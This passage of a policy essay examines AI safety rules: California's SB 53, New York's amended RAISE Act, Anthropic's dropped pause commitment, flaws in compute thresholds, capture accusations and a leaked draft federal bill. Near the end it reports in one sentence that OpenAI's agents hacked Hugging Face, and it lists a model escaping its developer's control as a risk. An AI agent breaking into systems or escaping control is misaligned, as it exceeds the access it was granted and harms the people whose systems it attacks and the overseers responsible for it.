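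California's version followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before asking a group of experts for advice. They emphasised transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that their report encouraged Senator Scott Wiener to make transparency the basis of his next bill, SB 53. An analysis by the California Legislature names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but they decide most of what goes into it. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

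New York soon used it as one. Its legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Legislators won back some of what they would have lost, and Hochul signed the amended law in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the main differences:

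| | RAISE as first passed | California's SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers that spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models, including over $5 million on one | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
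| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

Both states thus kept the document but left out the part of METR's proposal that would have made a company stop. New York did add an office with the power to write further rules, within the Department of Financial Services, which runs the BitLicense.

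### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its staff had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous line, but the lines had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't prove that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

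The company also admitted that the old policy gave it a bad incentive. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that finding that a model had crossed a line would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to avoid that finding. Even an honest employee might check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, like Koppl's econometrician.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the commitment to pause, and it turned the most demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that a company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful rivals. Earlier versions already had an escape clause for that situation. The clause in the first version applied only in an extreme emergency, while the one in the second applied whenever a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent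 safeguards.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. But they fear that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's original policy, will weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. Anthropic at least promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

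Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026. The internet's engineers could also correct their rules quickly while few people relied on them. But a company that can fix its policy without outside approval can weaken it just as easily. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, so changing the policy doesn't automatically change its obligations under California law.

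### Where the compute thresholds came from

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will take. For language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word fragment in the training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. That makes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

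Regulators liked this measure because nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists. More computation had also usually produced more capable models, and a high threshold would spare universities and start-ups, which couldn't afford to reach it.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave 10²⁶ operations used in training as an example of a possible threshold. President Joe Biden's executive order used the same number that October to decide which developers had to report to the government, though this doesn't prove that officials took it from the paper. No known model had needed that much computation to train. In December 2023 European negotiators settled on a lower threshold, 10²⁵, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and very few other models at the time. The AI Act presumes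 that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise.

Sara Hooker, one of Anderljung's co-authors, became a leading critic of these thresholds. In July 2024, while running a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, she argued that the link between computation and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Smaller models were overtaking larger ones, and developers could improve a finished model while adding little to its total computation. The policy analyst Dean Ball predicted "the fall of compute thresholds" in his newsletter that October. In Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he added that a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as the leading companies advance, including those of small firms that can't easily comply.

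Both kinds of problem appeared quickly. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models on many tests, though it was trained with a third of the computation set by the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one. A month later the company turned it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Ball writes that such models caught many thresholds "flat-footed". By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

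Ball estimated that training efficiency improves by around 400% a year. Even if it only quadruples each year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations will take about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is below both thresholds. A threshold can therefore become too strict for ordinary models and too lenient for dangerous ones at the same time.

The thresholds also leave out computation at the time of use. A customer who lets a model reason for longer may get a much better answer, but the model's legal status doesn't change. The thresholds have no obvious replacement. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI at the time of use in four settings, including national law and international agreements. None is central in all four, and six aren't central in any.

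### Repairs to the thresholds

President Trump revoked the executive order that first used the 10²⁶ threshold, but California and New York adopted the same number. They closed part of the gap by counting later training, such as the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that produces reasoning models. New York had also planned to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but it dropped that condition to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

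Ball would rather regulate companies than models, because a company's overall practices matter more than any single training run. The states' $500 million revenue test partly does this. But Route Fifty points out that AI start-ups may attract billions of dollars in investment while earning very little, and that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue. Neither state's law covers a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶, however capable those models are.

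The European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if other evidence supports it, and it can change that threshold without a new act of parliament. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can change them. Few of the early rules for other technologies had such provisions. Britain's fertility regulator, for example, can recommend a longer limit on embryo research but has to wait for Parliament to change the law.

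### Two opposite accusations of capture

Some critics think AI companies weaken any rule that would cost them money. Others think the companies most worried about safety want strict rules that their rivals can't afford to follow.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society before either state law existed. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen named lobbying and similar advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information. They mostly worried about weak rules or no rules. But none of them spoke for the industry, and they probably followed much of the same news, so the agreement of 15 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems.

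*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) drew its data directly from news coverage. It sorted the behaviour described in 100 articles into 27 "mechanisms of capture", such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from a researchers' private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. All but 11 of the Reuters articles described at least one mechanism.

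These figures count attempts at influence whether or not they changed a rule, so they can include failed lobbying campaigns, which aren't capture. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which doesn't make the original judgements more reliable.

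David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in the other direction. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, largely spared companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

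Amodei's answer is convincing about start-ups but weaker about large rivals, because Anthropic had already written a framework and they might have had to start from scratch. Most of them had also published one by then, though, and the cost is trivial for a company like Google. Wei and colleagues noted that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser, and Sacks had spent years investing in technology companies, but neither man's interests are enough to determine who was right.

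Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that, whatever anyone's motives, laws written for a new technology tend to protect established companies and soon go out of date. He thinks courts should therefore mostly rely on older principles, such as liability for causing harm. The thresholds support his point about going out of date. But people can usually sue for damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

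### Who weakened New York's law?

There is better evidence for the claim that companies weaken rules. New York's legislature had passed a bill against which the governor's changes can be measured. Those changes removed the audit and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, complained of "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Route Fifty reports that California had also changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers.

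Carpenter and Moss would still ask for evidence that the companies caused the change in New York. Hochul may have wanted the two states to have the same rules, which would make compliance and enforcement easier. The first bill also may not have served the public better in every respect. An annual audit is useful only if competent, independent auditors exist, and Anthropic has argued that there are no well-established organisations for a broad outside review of its risk reports.

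Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of California's expert group, has since accepted a job as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Like Benjamin Lawsky's move to Ripple's board, this is weak evidence of what Cuéllar wanted when he worked on the report.

Companies could also gain influence by burying officials in technical detail, as Wagner described. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory, but only for public comments, and companies can also influence officials in private meetings. Many of the documents were also requests for information,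 which give companies less reason to prepare for a lawsuit than proposals do.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in 2026

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

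Those two figures already appear in SB 53, where they define the risks that a company must plan for and describe. In Anthropic's draft, they limited when the government could act. Officials could not have blocked a model on the grounds that they expected it to kill forty people. A figure that works well for deciding what belongs in a report may be far too high for an emergency power.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat. It argues that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic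 called that part "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that policymakers had asked to see the company's published ideas in legal form, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft shown to Congress becomes the starting point for bargaining, so a company that opens with a weak draft can expect to end up with something even weaker.

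The draft is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, since a company trying to shut out its rivals would hardly limit the government's power to block their models. The draft better fits the charge of weakening. But the bill hasn't become law, so we can't judge its outcome yet. Its evaluators would also have depended on their clients, as the providers that decide domain name disputes do, because the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

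Many of the harshest critics were AI safety advocates, a group with close social and financial ties to Anthropic. Those ties did not stop them from objecting within days of the leak. But congressional offices had seen the text earlier, and outsiders could criticise it only because someone gave it to a reporter.

### What the authors might all have missed

Company frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. They contain little about discrimination or loss of privacy, the harms that Deborah Raji feared Congress would neglect. One would expect this gap from a group that learned to worry about catastrophe, but it is an error only if no other rule deals with those harms. The AI Act has separate requirements for AI used in hiring, lending and policing. In the United States, general laws against discrimination still apply, although they were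 not written for AI.

An earlier European panel was short of ethicists. According to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI had four among its 52 members. The group removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens because industry representatives wanted a more positive document. A participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Elected legislators later banned some of these practices in the AI Act, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but the Act does not cover military uses.

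The third version of Anthropic's policy also removed its references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had never been a formal risk category. Five months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Nobody has suggested that this was a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses, so leaving cyber operations out may still have been reasonable, though the decision would look much worse after a larger attack.

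### Forecasts with known answers

Past forecasts are a more direct test of shared error. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on several tests. They expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of hard mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50%. But the forecasters overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

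The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with AI specialists, experts on other risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. One question was whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% on average, and the domain experts at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025.

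Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected the error, because both were wrong in the same direction. Events with a 9% chance do happen, so one result can't show that a 9% forecast was foolish. But both groups also underestimated progress on other tests of AI ability in the same exercise, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation.

These errors are evidence against the idea that experts generally exaggerate how fast AI is improving. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because someone can correctly predict that a model will solve olympiad problems and still be wrong about whether it will hurt anyone. Underestimating progress can still lead to bad rules. In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels undefined because they seemed too far from the systems of the time, and by early 2026 it was abandoning them as impractical for one company to meet alone.

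### Applying the three questions

**Frontier safety frameworks.** The first frameworks assumed, wrongly at least for biology, that developers could reliably tell when a model had crossed a dangerous line. People warned at the time that they might not be able to. METR itself wrote in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught real dangers without constant false alarms. Siméon Campos argued in the forum post "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong" (listed in elifland, 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies*) that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and let companies promise more than they would deliver. He made this argument more than two years before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and his reasons held up well.

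Campos worked in AI safety, and so did the people who defended the policies on the same forum, so the error isn't evidence that the field needed outsiders. A specialist in nuclear or aviation safety might still have made his argument more persuasive. Anthropic revised its policy once the fault was clear. The state laws still let companies set their own danger thresholds. California's has been in force for less than a year and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether allowing this was a mistake.

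**Compute thresholds.** DeepSeek showed that training computation is a poor measure of a model's ability. It may still be useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look, which is all that many of its supporters claimed. The American and European officials who chose the thresholds in 2023 had a reasonable excuse, because Hooker didn't publish her criticism until 2024 and reasoning models didn't yet exist. California and New York have less excuse, since they adopted 10²⁶ after both had appeared. They kept the number but improved its definition, so the last question is only partly answered.

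Regulatory capture is unproven in AI's first safety rules. The argument that SB 53 is a barrier to start-ups is weak. The changes to New York's law clearly favoured developers, but nobody has shown that developers caused them or that the public is worse off. Anthropic's draft bill can't be judged as a rule unless Congress adopts some of it.

### What would show that the rules work or fail

The new incident reports will be some of the best evidence about the frameworks. If a model causes serious harm of a kind that its developer had examined in its framework and judged acceptable, regulators will have reason to doubt that companies should set their own limits. If no framework covered that kind of harm, the authors probably shared a blind spot. The frameworks will look better if companies' records show that they delayed releases or added safeguards because of a test result, and outside evaluators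 agree that the danger was real.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that companies may comply only on paper because pausing is so expensive. Evaluators working inside the companies could check this by comparing their own judgement of a model's danger with the company's. If the company consistently rates the danger lower, and later events support the evaluators, self-interest becomes a likely explanation.

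Anyone with enough test results could check the thresholds. Suppose evaluators find ten models with a dangerous ability, and four of them took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed 40% of the dangerous models. The evaluators would also need to count the harmless models above the threshold, because one that covers nearly every model does little to identify the dangerous ones.

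To test for capture, someone could compare successive drafts of each law with what companies asked for and when. Changes that closely follow private requests and have no public argument behind them would support the charge against the companies. Sacks's theory instead predicts that fewer new developers will grow past $500 million in revenue in the United States than would have without the laws. This effect will be hard to measure, because the cost of chips probably keeps out far more competitors than the laws' filing requirements do.

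To test for shared blind spots, safety researchers, ethics researchers and people who doubt both could each forecast the same outcomes, such as the number of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks or proven cases of discrimination in a given year. Comparing their errors would show how often the groups make the same mistakes, as Cooke measured for other experts. If their mistakes differ, a government would gain a good deal by consulting all of them.
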